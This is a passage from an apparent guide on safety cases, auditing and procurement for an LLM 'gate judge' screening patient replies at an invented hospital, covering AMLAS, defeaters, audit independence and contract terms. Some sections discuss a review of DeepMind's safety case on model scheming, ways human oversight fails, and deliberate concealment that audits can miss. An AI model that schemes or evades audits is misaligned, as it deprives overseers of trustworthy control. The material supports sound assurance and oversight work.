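A safety case has three basic parts. A claim is a statement that is either true or false, such as "at most 5% of the drafts sent unread are unacceptable". Evidence consists of facts that people can trust, such as the supplier's count of 15 unacceptable drafts among the 420 that the judge passed. The argument is the reason the evidence supports the claim. Here, it is that the hospital's drafts are like the supplier's and that the same judge will assess them in the same way. This is the weakest part of the hospital's case, but people often leave it unstated because the numbers seem sufficient.

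A defeater is a stated reason why a claim might be false or its evidence insufficient. If clinicians found that 10% of the replies sent last month were unacceptable, the claim would be false for that month. If the hospital learned that the supplier's clinicians had seen the judge's verdicts before labelling the drafts, the claim might still be true, but the test would support it less strongly. Whoever writes the safety case records both kinds of doubt, then either answers each one or marks it as unresolved.

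### What AMLAS requires

*Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* (Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues, 2021) describes a six-stage method, developed at the University of York, for building the part of a safety case that concerns a machine-learning component. At each stage, developers produce evidence and write the part of the argument that it supports.

| Stage | What developers do | What this means for the gate judge |
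|---|---|---|
| 1. Scoping | Describe the system, its surroundings and the component, and decide what the component must do to keep the system safe | Start from the 5% limit and describe the patients, the guardrail and the clinicians' role |
| 2. Requirements | Turn that duty into measurable requirements on the model, and check the translation | Set a minimum specificity for each group of messages |
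| 3. Data | State what the data must be like, obtain them and check them | Sample and label local drafts; ask the supplier about its own data |
| 4. Learning | Create the model and test it during development | Ask the supplier, since the hospital trained nothing |
| 5. Verification | Check the finished model against the requirements | Compare the judge's verdicts with clinicians' labels |
| 6. Deployment | Integrate the model into the system and test the result | Run the gate with the hospital's own guardrail and drafting LLM before it releases anything |

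The stages form a loop. If verification shows that the model misses a requirement under some conditions, developers may have to collect different data, retrain the model or reconsider the requirement. *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (2022), which applies AMLAS to a pedestrian detector for a car's emergency brakes, reports that the whole process produced 34 pieces of safety evidence.

The method only partly suits a purchased LLM judge. Hawkins and colleagues wrote it mainly for models that developers train once on labelled examples and then leave unchanged. The supplier of a prompted judge may itself have bought the underlying LLM, in which case neither the supplier nor the hospital can fully document stages 3 and 4. The hospital has to rely more on stages 5 and 6, which it can carry out itself.

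AMLAS also explicitly assumes that somebody has set the system's safety limit correctly, and the safety case for the whole system has to justify that assumption. York's eight-stage guidance for whole systems, which Lloyd's Register Foundation's *AAIP launch new guidance on the safety of autonomous systems* describes, sits above AMLAS. At the hospital, if the judge performs as it did in the supplier's test, it will pass 5,880 drafts a week for English-speaking adults, and about 210 of them (3.6%) will be unacceptable. That rate is within the limit, but a safety case about the judge cannot establish that 210 bad replies a week are tolerable.

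Hawkins and colleagues suggest three sources for such a limit: the performance of an existing system, a published standard, or the views of people who know the setting. The hospital could measure how often its clinicians' own replies are unacceptable. If that rate were 1%, the managers would find 5% hard to defend.

### From a limit on the system to a requirement on one model

Translating the limit into a requirement takes some arithmetic, because a system's failure rate depends on more than the model. Pai works through an aircraft system that warns pilots when they taxi towards a No Entry sign. A missed warning is a minor failure, since the pilots are also looking for signs. The safety assessment he uses allots missed signs a probability of 4 in 10,000 per flight, then halves it to 2 in 10,000 for the component that detects them, because an average flight encounters two signs.

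The component examines 12 successive images and confirms a sign if the model detects it in enough of them, say six. If misses in different images were independent, the model could miss the sign in 12% of images and the component would still meet its target of at most 2 missed signs in 10,000. Holding the model to that target on each image would then be far stricter than necessary. But fog that hides a sign in one image will probably hide it in the next, so anyone who relies on the 12% figure has to defend the assumption of independence.

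For the hospital, a 5% limit means at most one bad draft for every 19 good ones that the judge passes. Suppose 100 of 1,000 drafts are bad. With a sensitivity of 0.90, the judge passes 810 of the 900 good ones, so it may pass no more than 810 ÷ 19, or about 42, of the bad ones. It has to stop the other 58. In general, with *b* for the share of drafts that are bad and *L* for the limit:

minimum specificity = 1 − sensitivity × (*L* ÷ (1 − *L*)) × ((1 − *b*) ÷ *b*)

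| Share of drafts that are bad | Minimum specificity |
|---|---|
| 5% | 0.10 |
| 10% | 0.57 |
| 15% | 0.73 |
| 20% | 0.81 |
| 30% | 0.89 |

The specificity the judge needs therefore depends on the group and the drafting LLM. Its measured specificity of 0.70 meets the limit only while fewer than about 13.6% of drafts are bad. If the supplier changed the drafting LLM and the share of bad drafts rose to 15%, the hospital would exceed its limit even with the same judge.

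The requirement also depends on the rest of the system and the people overseeing the model. Hawkins and colleagues allow a less strict requirement when a part of the system that doesn't use machine learning provides a backup. They also want developers to account for human oversight, including automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine's output too readily. The gate judge has no backup once it passes a draft, so it must be required to meet the full limit by itself.

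### The argument for the gate judge

The top claim is that at most 5% of the drafts sent unread are unacceptable. The hospital applies it to each group separately, and five subclaims support it:

| Subclaim | Evidence so far | Defeaters |
|---|---|---|
| Version: the hospital runs the judge that the supplier tested | The version in the logs matches the test report | The supplier has not confirmed the prompt, and could change the judge without notice |
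| Evidence: the test has sound ground truth | Clinicians labelled 500 drafts | They may have seen the judge's verdicts, or used another definition of "acceptable"; the supplier ran the test itself |
| Coverage: the test drafts resemble the hospital's | 480 drafts concern English-speaking adults, who send 70% of the messages | The test has no Spanish drafts or photos and only 20 drafts about children; its drafts may not have passed through a guardrail |
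| Local performance: at most 5% of the hospital's own passed drafts are unacceptable | No local labels yet; 3.6% in the supplier's test | The 95% interval runs from 2.2% to 5.8%; more local drafts may be bad to begin with |
| Manner of use: each message gets one draft and one verdict, and nobody trains on the verdicts | The logs show one draft and one verdict per message | A manager could allow retries later; the supplier has not confirmed that it doesn't train on the verdicts |

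Each of the five subclaims still has at least one open defeater, so the case does not yet support sending any reply unread. Some defeaters can be resolved with just a letter from the supplier, while others need clinicians' time.

The subclaims also depend on one another. A sound local test would make the supplier's test much less important, because the hospital would no longer have to generalize from someone else's drafts to its own. But the local results would apply to next month only if the version and the way it is used stayed the same. The hospital would also have to answer the defeaters about ground truth for its own test.

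A weak case often has one subclaim for each document that happens to exist. Gaps are easier to find by supposing that all five subclaims are true and asking how the top claim could still be false. At the hospital, for example, medical guidance could change, so the manager responsible for the case should add this as a defeater.

### Choosing what to do with each group

An audit can lead to five broad decisions:

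| Decision | What speaks for it | What it costs |
|---|---|---|
| Accept | The evidence covers the real use, and the whole margin of error lies within the limit | Some errors will still reach people |
| Restrict | The evidence is good for some groups and missing for others | The system needs a dependable way to sort cases, and saves less time |
| Add a human check | Errors are serious, and a qualified person could recognise them | Staff time, and the errors that staff miss |
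| Replace | Ordinary code or another evaluator would do the job better | The replacement needs its own evidence |
| Stop | Harm is likely to exceed the limit and no other control can work soon enough | The benefits disappear, and the old process had errors too |

People usually respond to a poor result by adding a human check, and they tend to overrate it. Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026) warn in *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* that human oversight fails in predictable ways. Reviewers suffer from automation bias and time pressure, become numb to frequent alerts and can be swayed by what a model writes. A model may also produce more than anyone can read.

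The hospital can calculate what share of bad drafts its clinicians need to catch. Suppose a fifth of Spanish drafts are bad and a clinician reads all of them, correcting each error she notices. To keep bad replies to 5%, she has to catch at least three-quarters of the bad drafts. A careful clinician may well do that on a quiet morning, but she may not at the end of a long shift, after reading 80 plausible drafts. The hospital can test whether she does by occasionally placing a known bad draft in the queue and blocking it from reaching a patient.

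Reading the week's 10,000 drafts also takes 333 hours at two minutes each, which is the work of more than eight full-time staff. If the judge could release replies only to English-speaking adults, clinicians would still read 4,120 drafts, which take 137 hours. That would save well over half of the reading time.

The findings lead to these decisions:

| Group | Messages a week | Finding | Decision |
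|---|---|---|---|
| English, about an adult | 7,000 | Probably within the limit, but the test is too small to be sure and the supplier has not confirmed the prompt | Keep clinicians reading every draft and collect more labels |
| English, about a child | 1,200 | 20 test drafts, with no separate results | Send to a clinician |
| Spanish | 1,300 | No evidence | Send to a clinician |
| With a photo | 500 | No evidence | Send to a clinician |

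Adults on chemotherapy are an exception within the first group, and a clinician keeps reading their drafts whatever the labels show.

For the other English-speaking adults, the hospital can label only drafts that the judge passes, because the claim covers only those. If the true share of bad drafts is 3.6%, a sample of 900 has only about an even chance of producing a 95% interval entirely below 5%. A sample of 1,700 raises the chance to about 80%. If two clinicians each spend two minutes on every draft, labeling that sample takes 113 hours of clinician time, less than the 196 hours that clinicians now spend each week reading the drafts in this group that the judge would release.

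The managers should agree on the consequences before anyone counts:

- If at most 67 of the 1,700 drafts are bad, the interval lies below 5% and the local performance subclaim holds.
- If 103 or more are bad, the interval lies above 5% and the hospital replaces the judge or gives up unread replies.
- If the number falls in between, the hospital collects a fresh sample or restricts the judge to a narrower group, such as questions about appointments, and tests it there.

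The safety case should also fix the sample size in advance. Someone who checks the running total every day and stops as soon as it looks good is more likely to accept a judge that was just lucky. Even a test on 40 bad drafts would not justify sending replies unread while the supplier's answers about the prompt and training are missing.

### What safety cases for frontier AI can teach a buyer

Safety cases for the most capable AI models deal with much larger dangers but have run into some of the same problems. Barrett and colleagues spent about four person-months reviewing a public case in which Google DeepMind argues that its model Gemini 2.5 Pro lacks the ability to cause severe harm by scheming, which means covertly pursuing goals that its developers did not intend. The reviewers praise the case as unusually explicit. They could not tell whether DeepMind had used it to make a deployment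 decision or had published it as research, and they assessed it by the standards for a deployment decision.

They first tried to establish which system the case covered. It was unclear whether "AI model" meant only the LLM or also its tools, memory and guardrails. "Internal deployment" could have meant use within Google DeepMind or across Google, which has about 185,000 employees and runs services such as Search and Android. Evidence that is sufficient for one of these might be far from sufficient for the other. The hospital would create a similar ambiguity if it wrote "the judge is safe" without naming the prompt, the guardrail and the groups of patients.

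The reviewers next looked for an assessment of criticality, which determines how strong the evidence has to be. They found none, so they made their own based on how severe the harm could be, how much exposure there was to it, and how well people could control the situation. All three factors suggested high criticality, though the last two were uncertain. By the same factors, the hospital's gate also needs strong evidence, because a bad reply could kill a patient, thousands of replies go out each week, and nobody can correct one before the patient reads it.

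The third gap concerned validity boundaries, the conditions under which a case stops holding. DeepMind expected its case to cover immediate successors of the model within four months, but did not tie this to anything measurable. Meanwhile, developers were working to improve abilities such as planning, which are useful in a product but could also help a model to scheme. Barrett and colleagues recommend stating boundaries by version, deployment and capability, with triggers for a new assessment. The hospital's scope statement already sets most of the boundaries for its case. The requirement worked out above adds a trigger if clinicians find more than 13.6% of English drafts unacceptable, because the judge's specificity would then be too low.

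Lee, Zhu and colleagues offer reusable parts to try to make safety cases easier to build. They sort claims, arguments and evidence into types, arrange them in templates and add four patterns for recurring problems. The patterns cover abilities that developers discover through testing, evaluation without ground truth, systems that keep changing, and decisions based on a risk threshold. They illustrate the approach with an AI system that evaluates tenders for a government.

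The pattern for missing ground truth uses a comparative claim that the new system is no worse than the old one. This can be reasonable if people already accept the old system's risk. But before the hospital could claim that the gate does no worse, it would have to measure how often clinicians' replies are bad, which takes the same labelling that the comparison seemed to avoid. The pattern for changing systems is more useful here. It links claims to live measurements, so a new prompt hash in the nightly log could automatically reopen the version subclaim.

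Developers have begun to make safety cases part of their own process. In September 2026, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argued that structured safety documentation should be required before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues. Ideally, this documentation would amount to a safety case, but OpenAI called that "an aspirational north star" and acknowledged it would be hard to match the rigour of aviation or nuclear power. Two months later, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* said the company had introduced safety cases and required a safety review before a model moved to the next stage. OpenAI's internal Safety Advisory Group may review these decisions, overseen by a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board.

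### Who should review the case

A company that reviews its own case has an interest in the result, but hiring an outside reviewer doesn't solve every problem. In *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?*, Ghanem and Al-Bander (2026) propose grading an audit's independence from 0 to 3 in three respects. They designed the protocol for AI agents, which act with little supervision, but its questions also make sense for an automatic gate.

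| Grade | Who controls the auditor | What technology the auditor shares with the audited system | Who could alter the evidence unnoticed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | The system or its operators review themselves | The same model family, tools and guardrails | The system itself |
| 1 | Another team in the same reporting line | A different model version, but some shared tools, guardrails or hosting | The operator or provider, through its logs |
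| 2 | A separate organisation that the audited party pays | A different model family, supplier and tools | Only a provider that fabricates records before committing them |
| 3 | A body that a third party appoints and pays, with enforceable access | No learned component in common | Only someone who breaks the secure hardware or a similar root of trust |

The overall grade is the lowest of the three. A regulator's auditor using the audited company's own model to read that company's self-reports would get 0, no matter how strong the regulator's legal powers were.

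Because of the middle column, auditors have to include their own LLM tools in the inventory, with the same record as every other evaluator. Suppose the hospital's reviewer has an LLM read the logs and pick out suspicious drafts for clinicians to label. The clinicians would then see only the drafts that the LLM picked. If the gate judge uses the same model, the LLM may well miss the same bad drafts. The review's overall grade would then be 0. It would score 1 for control because the reviewer works for the hospital, 0 for technology because the model is the same, and 1 for evidence because the supplier keeps the logs.

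The reviewer could raise it to 1 without hiring anyone, by using a short program to draw the sample at random and having clinicians read the drafts themselves. If a supplier refuses to disclose which model it uses, the protocol caps the technology grade at 1, because the model might be the same one the auditor uses. A named person with the authority to withhold approval must also sign the opinion. An AI system may help prepare the opinion but may not issue it.

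Ghanem and Al-Bander calculated what these differences might be worth. They asked how often an audit would find and report a fault that the audited system had missed, taking the worst of four types of fault:

| Audit | Worst-case chance of finding and reporting the fault |
|---|---|
| Internal team, same model family, ordinary logs | 0% |
| Outside firm, same model family, tamper-evident records | 8.9% |
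| Internal team, no shared technology, records from secure hardware | 51.6% |

The comparison suggests that a hospital should change the auditor's tools before it pays for an outside firm. The percentages come from assumed values, though, not real audits, and their sizes changed considerably when the researchers varied the assumptions. The researchers also found that the lowest-grade rule can mislead. The internal team in the last row gets an overall grade of 1, yet it outperforms an audit with 2 in every column, which scores 45.8%. A report should therefore give all three grades.

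Even tamper-proof evidence may cover less than it seems to. One provider of verification tools had to exclude 82 web addresses from its own records because it might have read them only in part. For 74 of them, the tool had stopped reading at exactly its size limit. A signature on such a record would be genuine but would cover only the beginning of the page. Ghanem and Al-Bander want every important record to include whether the observation finished, which population it came from and what the auditor left out. The hospital's labelled sample should include the same three details, along with the number of messages that patients asked the hospital not to use.

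### Guarding against confirmation bias

A serious criticism of safety cases is that they encourage confirmation bias. Someone trying to show that a system is safe will look for supporting evidence, and a neat diagram can make a weak conclusion look solid. The hospital's managers, who bought the judge to save money, would also be writing the case for using it. Barrett and colleagues share this concern, and their review illustrates three ways to respond.

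Defeaters force the authors to state what could prove them wrong. On their own they are a limited safeguard, because authors can choose to list only the doubts they know how to answer. Barrett and colleagues therefore expect the risk from any defeater that remains in a safety-critical case to be assessed and explicitly accepted. At the hospital, a manager would have to sign a statement that replies may go out even though the supplier might be training on the judge's verdicts, and most managers would ask the supplier about this before signing.

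Independent challenge brings in people who want to find doubts that the case's authors missed. Barrett and colleagues set out to show that the system was not safe to deploy. The six reviewers each read the case alone and noted their concerns before discussing it, so that nobody adopted a colleague's view. They also wrote counter-cases, which are structured arguments against relying on the original. A counter-case for the hospital might argue that the guardrail leaves the judge only the subtler errors, which could push its specificity below 0.57. The limit would then fail even if only 10% of the remaining drafts were bad. Local labelling can settle whether this happens.

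A hospital can't spend four person-months on such a challenge for each of its six evaluators, and a reviewer whose job is to find fault may exaggerate small problems. Two clinicians from another hospital and a statistician might need a few days for the gate judge. A colleague could give the reranker, which the hospital ranks lowest, a much shorter check.

Whoever writes the safety case should also state how confident they are in it and which part they consider weakest. A single percentage would suggest more precision than they have. Two of the DeepMind reviewers tried formal methods for weighing evidence. The exercise helped them examine the evidence from several angles, but the outputs were not directly useful. The team reported its judgments in words, such as "moderate" or "weak" confirmation. In those terms, the hospital has moderate support for the claim that the tested judge met the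 limit on the supplier's English drafts. It has weak support for the claim that the judge in use will meet it for the hospital's own English-speaking adults, and none for patients who write in Spanish or send photos.

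## Obtaining evidence and notice of changes from suppliers

Several of the open doubts in the invented hospital's safety case concern facts that only the supplier of its drafting service knows. The hospital needs to learn whether the judging prompt in the supplier's test is the one now in use, whether the 500 test drafts had been through a guardrail, whether anyone trains a model on the judge's verdicts, and how the judge did on the 20 drafts about children. The supplier could answer all of this in a short letter, but the hospital didn't ask before it signed, and nothing in the contract obliges the supplier to reply. The contract is due for renewal in six months, so the hospital can ask again before then, when the supplier has a reason to answer because it could lose the renewal.

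### Questions for each stage of a purchase

IEEE 3119-2025, a standard from the engineering association IEEE (2025), sets out a process for buying AI systems. Its abstract lists five stages: defining the problem, preparing the solicitation (the buyer's request for offers), evaluating vendors and their products, negotiating the contract, and monitoring it afterwards. The project began in 2021 with government buyers in mind. Gisele Waters, who chaired the working group, wrote in the IEEE Standards Association's *Process Model and Requirements Aimed at AI Procurement* that traditional government purchasing no longer suited such technology.

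A hospital can work in the same order. The questions below follow the five stages but are specific to learned evaluators and don't come from the standard.

| Stage | Question | Sufficient answer | Evasive answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Problem definition | To the buyer's own managers: "What will happen without a person because of this model's verdict, and how many errors can we accept?" | An action, a limit and the groups it applies to | "It will support our clinicians" |
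| Solicitation | "Which trained models in your product score, sort, filter or block anything, and which ones scored its training data?" | A list with makers, versions and what each verdict changes, and "unknown" where the supplier doesn't know | The name of the main LLM and nothing else |
| Solicitation | "In your latest test, how many acceptable and unacceptable items did each one pass and reject, by group?" | Four counts for each group, with a date | "Over 95% accurate" |
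| Evaluation | "Who labelled the test items, by what written criteria, and could they see the model's verdicts?" | The labellers' qualifications, the criteria and a plain yes or no | "Experts validated it" |
| Evaluation | "Which version, prompt and pass mark did you test, and which will we get?" | Matching identifiers, or a list of the differences | "You will always have our latest model" |
| Evaluation | "May we run our own cases through the configuration we would use, and keep each result?" | Yes, with a date and a way to submit cases | An offer of a guided demonstration |
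| Negotiation | "How long before a change will you tell us, and how long can we keep the old version?" | Two numbers of days, and a list of the changes that count | "We announce material changes in our release notes" |
| Negotiation | "Do you or your suppliers train anything on our data or on this model's verdicts?" | A yes or no for each, which the supplier will put in the contract | "We take privacy very seriously" |
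| Negotiation | "Which of these promises could your own suppliers stop you from keeping?" | The upstream models, and any dates for retiring them | "We work only with trusted partners" |
| Monitoring | "What have you changed since our last test, and what did you retest?" | A dated list, even an empty one, with results before and after | "Performance keeps improving" |

The evasive answers may all be true. For example, experts may have validated the judge only by approving its rubric, without reading any drafts. The hospital should ask once more for the missing number or document. If the next reply includes neither, the hospital should fill in the record as if no evidence existed. An answer of "we don't know" is more useful than an evasive one, because the hospital then knows what to test itself.

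Buyers tend to rush the first stage because no supplier is waiting for an answer. But if a hospital writes down its 5% limit and the share of its messages that are in Spanish before inviting offers, suppliers will find it harder to choose a measure later that makes their product look good. The hospital can also have every bidder run the same local cases, so that it can compare their results, which isn't possible with those in CASRA's survey.

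The answers should then become an annex to the contract, because an email from a salesperson may not be binding.

### Terms that make an audit possible

An audit needs six things from the supplier's contract: a list of the embedded evaluators, fixed versions, notice before changes, access to logs and per-item results, a right to test, and a right to end the contract if the supplier withholds evidence. Without these terms, the supplier's answers apply only to the day it gave them. Public model contract clauses provide wording for some of the terms.

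The European Commission's *Model contractual clauses for the public procurement of High-Risk AI* (2025) are a voluntary template for public bodies. In the United States, the Office of Management and Budget's memo *Driving Efficient Acquisition of Artificial Intelligence in Government* (2025) sets rules for federal agencies' purchases under solicitations issued since September 30, 2025. A JD Supra article summarises the memo's monitoring requirements.

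The General Services Administration (GSA), which arranges contracts for many agencies, went further in March 2026 with a draft clause, *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026). Fox Rothschild's *What GSA's New Draft AI Procurement Clause Could Mean* (2026) says the clause would have required contractors to disclose any AI system they used in performing the contract. Crowell & Moring's *AI for Government* (2026) explains that the draft also covered change management and performance standards, and would have overridden sellers' own terms.

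Industry objected strongly, and in June GSA published a revised draft. Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026) lists the concessions, including an exemption for trade secrets from the documentation duties. GSA requested comments on the revised draft, *General Services Acquisition Regulation; Acquisition of Information and Communication Technology* (2026), by August 3. The draft imposed no duties by itself.

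| Term | EU model clauses | US federal documents |
|---|---|---|
| List of embedded evaluators | Technical documentation describes the components and any third-party models, but needn't say which are evaluators | OMB has agencies consider when to require disclosure of AI use; GSA's March draft would have required it |
| Fixed versions | No such term; the definition of the system includes new versions | OMB wants the components needed to run and monitor the AI to stay available as long as necessary |
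| Notice before changes | Updated documentation, but only after a "substantial modification" | GSA's March draft covered change management |
| Logs and per-item results | Supplier keeps the logs and hands them over at the end; real-time access is optional; documentation includes test logs and signed reports | OMB encourages documentation that lets agencies track performance |
| Right to test | Supplier tests in the buyer's environment on request; buyer may audit once a year or after a substantial modification | OMB recommends realistic tests before purchase; contracts must allow regular evaluation afterwards, according to JD Supra |
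| Exit | Supplier is in default if it doesn't fix the faults an audit found by the buyer's deadline | Under GSA's June draft, the government would have to give written notice and time to fix the fault before terminating for cause |

The list of embedded evaluators must include those from the supplier's own suppliers. *GSA Proposes Sweeping AI Data Safeguarding Rules for LLM Contractors* (Letson, Fuentes and Delmare, 2026) explains that the June draft's duties would apply throughout the LLM supply chain, including to developers that have no contract with the government. A single hospital can't impose duties on such developers, so it should make its direct supplier responsible for getting answers from them. An AI bill of materials can provide part of the list.

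OMB's memo exempts common commercial products in which AI is a minor feature, such as a word processor that corrects spelling. This spares agencies a great deal of paperwork, but the exemption is unsuitable for a hospital to copy because evaluators go unnoticed in products that people buy for another purpose.

The European clauses have gaps around the events most likely to invalidate an audit. A change counts as a substantial modification only if the supplier's original assessment didn't foresee it and it affects compliance or the system's intended purpose. The supplier judges this first, and may not know how a new prompt affects the system until someone tests it. In *When Generic Prompt Improvements Hurt*, Commey (2026) added general-purpose rules to the prompts of two small LLMs that answered questions from retrieved documents. One model met the requirements on 26 of 30 test cases without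 these rules and on 9 with them. Stronger instructions about output format improved both models on a different task. The experiment was small, but it shows how a supplier could make a harmful change in good faith and describe it as an improvement.

The hospital should therefore require notice of any change to the judge's model, prompt, pass mark or parser, the guardrail's settings, or the drafting LLM, even if the supplier considers the change minor. The notice period should be at least as long as the retest. Labelling 1,700 passed drafts takes 113 hours of clinicians' time, or nearly eight weeks at 15 hours a week. The hospital should ask for 60 days' notice, with access to the new version from the first day and the old version running until the last. With 14 days' notice, it would have to switch off the gate or run it untested.

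A supplier should not have to wait 60 days to close a security hole. For urgent fixes, the contract can allow an immediate change with same-day notice, provided that clinicians then read every draft until the retest is complete.

Per-item results take the supplier little effort to provide and help the hospital a great deal. A file with 500 rows, each giving the patient group, the clinicians' label and the judge's verdict, would show how many of the 50 unacceptable drafts were about children and how many of those the judge passed. The hospital could then calculate the reweighted results, which it can't do from the totals alone. In live use, each log entry should give the time, the version, the prompt's hash, the score and the verdict.

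To use its right to test, the hospital needs a way to submit drafts to the judge without sending anything to a patient, and a promise that nobody will train on those drafts. OMB asks agencies to include contract terms that permanently bar suppliers from training publicly or commercially available AI on non-public government data without consent. The hospital has another reason to want this, since a judge trained on its test cases would do better on them than on new messages.

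The European clauses also leave the buyer to specify the required accuracy in an annex. If the buyer leaves it blank, the supplier can comply with a judge that misses most bad drafts. The hospital could require that at most 5% of the drafts the judge passes be unacceptable to its clinicians, in a random sample from each group for which it uses the gate. Sanchez-Graells, in *No meaningful progress on EU model clauses for AI procurement*, complains that the commentary accompanying the clauses gives little guidance on how to put them into practice.

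An exit clause needs a deadline. The hospital might give the supplier 30 days to answer a question about evidence and another 30 to fix any problem. If the supplier misses either deadline, the hospital may leave without a penalty and take its logs. This hospital can leave more easily than most because its clinicians are already reading every draft until the evidence improves.

Even the US government had to make concessions in its draft, so a hospital is unlikely to get every term it wants. Notice before changes and the right to test are the two terms to insist on, because with both the hospital can produce most of the missing evidence itself.

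### What the EU AI Act requires

Some of this will become a legal duty for high-risk AI systems in the European Union. Article 13 of the EU AI Act requires the provider, usually the supplier, to give deployers instructions for use. The instructions must state the level of accuracy that the provider tested the system against and that deployers can expect, including the metrics used. They must also describe known and foreseeable circumstances that could affect that accuracy and, where appropriate, how the system performs for particular groups of people.

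Article 26 puts a matching duty on the deployer, which here would be the hospital. To the extent that it controls the input data, it must ensure that the data are relevant and sufficiently representative for the system's intended purpose. The hospital can't control what patients write, but it decides which messages go to the judge. If the instructions give accuracy only for English, the hospital could sensibly send Spanish messages to clinicians instead.

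The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) reports that an amending law postponed these duties to December 2, 2027 for uses that the Act itself lists as high-risk, and to August 2, 2028 for AI in products already subject to EU safety rules, such as medical devices.

A buyer needn't wait, because the European Commission's model clauses contain almost the same list of instructions and bind the supplier as soon as both sides sign. But neither the Act nor the clauses guarantee the evidence an auditor of evaluators most needs, because a supplier can state accuracy for the whole product rather than the judge inside it, and can leave out the result for each test item.

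### Secrecy and possible compromises

Suppliers have good reasons for withholding information. A judging prompt may have taken months to write, and a competitor could copy it in seconds. Test drafts may contain patients' details, and a full account of what a guardrail misses would help someone evade it. The supplier's contract with the company that provides its LLM may also forbid disclosing anything about the model.

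*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler et al., 2026), which proposes ways to audit companies that develop the most capable AI models, takes such concerns seriously and suggests borrowing arrangements from other industries. Auditors can sign non-disclosure agreements or read sensitive documents on the company's premises. In mergers, "clean teams" review confidential information but stay out of decisions in which it would create a conflict of interest. The two sides can also use a secure computing environment that keeps each side's material hidden from the other. Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute have tried one, but only on small systems that were not in commercial use.

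The supplier can answer most of the hospital's questions by simpler means. It can keep its prompt secret and disclose only the hashes of the tested prompt and the live one. The hospital can then check that the two prompts are the same, provided the supplier reports both hashes honestly. The supplier can also remove the text from the 500 test results and send only the groups, labels and verdicts. For the guardrail, it could pay an independent laboratory to run the test and share the error rates with all its customers.

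If a supplier rejects every compromise and gives no adequate reason, Brundage and colleagues think auditors should draw adverse inferences, as financial auditors do. At the hospital, the reviewer would assume the less favourable answer to the unanswered question. For example, if the supplier refused to say whether anyone trains on the judge's verdicts, the reviewer would assume that someone does.

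### Testing a judge from the outside

The hospital can still run a black-box acceptance test, which examines only the judge's inputs and outputs. It runs the system on real messages while clinicians continue to read every draft. The messages should come from ordinary traffic, because a supplier that could recognise test cases could treat them differently. The hospital takes a random sample of 1,700 drafts that the judge passed for English-speaking adults, the sample size it has already chosen for its local test. It mixes in some drafts that the judge referred, so that the clinicians who label them can't guess the verdict. It then applies the limits it set in advance to the passed drafts.

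Deliberate tests can reveal limits that no document mentions. According to *Bye Bye PERSPECTIVE API* (Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues, 2026), Perspective, a Google service that scores online comments for toxicity, read only the first 501 characters of each text, and its published documentation omitted this limit. The hospital's longest drafts have 300 words, perhaps 1,800 characters. A reviewer could put a dangerous dose in the last sentence of one, submit it through the test route, and see whether the judge stops the draft.

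If at most 67 of the 1,700 passed drafts are unacceptable, the hospital has good evidence that the system met its limit for that group in those weeks. But this doesn't establish how good the judge is. If the LLM wrote very few bad drafts in those weeks, the system would have met the limit even if the judge stopped almost none of them, and the hospital would find this out only when the LLM got worse. To measure the judge, clinicians would also have to label a fair sample of the drafts it referred. The test also can't show rare problems, such as errors in replies to chemotherapy patients with a fever, or whether the supplier will run the same judge next week.

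In the safety case, a good result would support the subclaim about local performance, but the subclaims about the version and the manner of use would remain unresolved. Because the hospital counts a condition as failed if nobody can check it, it couldn't send replies that no clinician has read on this evidence alone. It could let the judge sort the clinicians' queue so that they read the most doubtful drafts first, before they get tired.

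### How access limits what an auditor can conclude

Brundage and colleagues describe four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), which relate an auditor's access to the confidence that others can place in the findings:

| Level | Access and time | What the auditor can establish | What could still escape the auditor |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Weeks to a few months; use of several versions of a system, with safety classifiers on or off, and some internal documents | That one system has no glaring problems | Differences between the documents and actual practice; any deliberate concealment |
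| AAL-2 | Months; deeper technical access, samples of test logs, and staff interviews | That the company's own tests can be reproduced, and that the audited model is the one in use | Problems in parts the auditor didn't sample; long-running concealment |
| AAL-3 | Several years; full access to all models, with continuous monitoring | That the company is very probably not cutting corners or hiding major changes | Sophisticated deception that compromises the monitoring itself |
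| AAL-4 | Continuous; tamper-evident records, hardware checks and unannounced inspections | That the company is keeping its commitments, even if it had wanted to deceive | Methods of evasion that nobody has thought of |

The researchers designed the levels for frontier developers and for audits of whole companies, so a hospital can't simply claim one for its gate judge. These audits also cost far more than an audit of a single judge would. The researchers estimate, with great uncertainty, $300,000 to $600,000 for AAL-1 and at least $1 million for AAL-2, and they consider the two highest levels not yet feasible.

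The principle still applies, though. The hospital's black-box test involves less access than AAL-1, since the reviewer can't compare versions, switch off the guardrail or read internal documents, so the report on it should claim less. The reviewer might report that the replies the judge approved for English-speaking adults met the 5% limit over six weeks, but that they could not confirm which version of the judge had approved them.

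If the supplier let the reviewer rerun the 500-draft test and confirm that the tested judge is the live one, the hospital would have, for this component, two of the assurances that AAL-2 offers for a company. This might take a few days of the supplier's time, so a refusal would more likely reflect unwillingness than the effort involved.

### What ends a finding's validity

Perspective is a well-documented case of a scoring service that changed while people relied on it. Jigsaw, a Google subsidiary, has offered it free since 2017, and at its peak it handled 500 million requests a day. News publishers used it to moderate comments, and AI developers used it to filter training data and grade finished models.

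Jigsaw retrained the model from time to time, which was reasonable because slurs and coded language change. But users couldn't stay on an old version and had no complete list of changes. Hartmann and colleagues report that Pozzobon and colleagues used a later version in 2023 to rescore a standard set of prompts. About 10,000 prompts moved from toxic to non-toxic and 232 moved the other way, so the number labelled toxic fell by 49%. The rescoring also changed the order of 37 language models on a toxicity ranking. A website that hid comments above a fixed score could have started letting more abuse through without changing any settings.

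The service is now due to close on December 31, 2026, according to Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*, and Jigsaw is offering no direct help with moving to another tool. Hartmann and colleagues have published Perspective's scores for 5.9 million pieces of text, so researchers can still study how it behaved, but after it closes nobody will be able to score a new comment with it or check an old result. The hospital can prepare for its supplier withdrawing the judge by keeping a set of labelled drafts with the judge's verdict on each. It could then run a replacement on the same drafts and see where the two differ.

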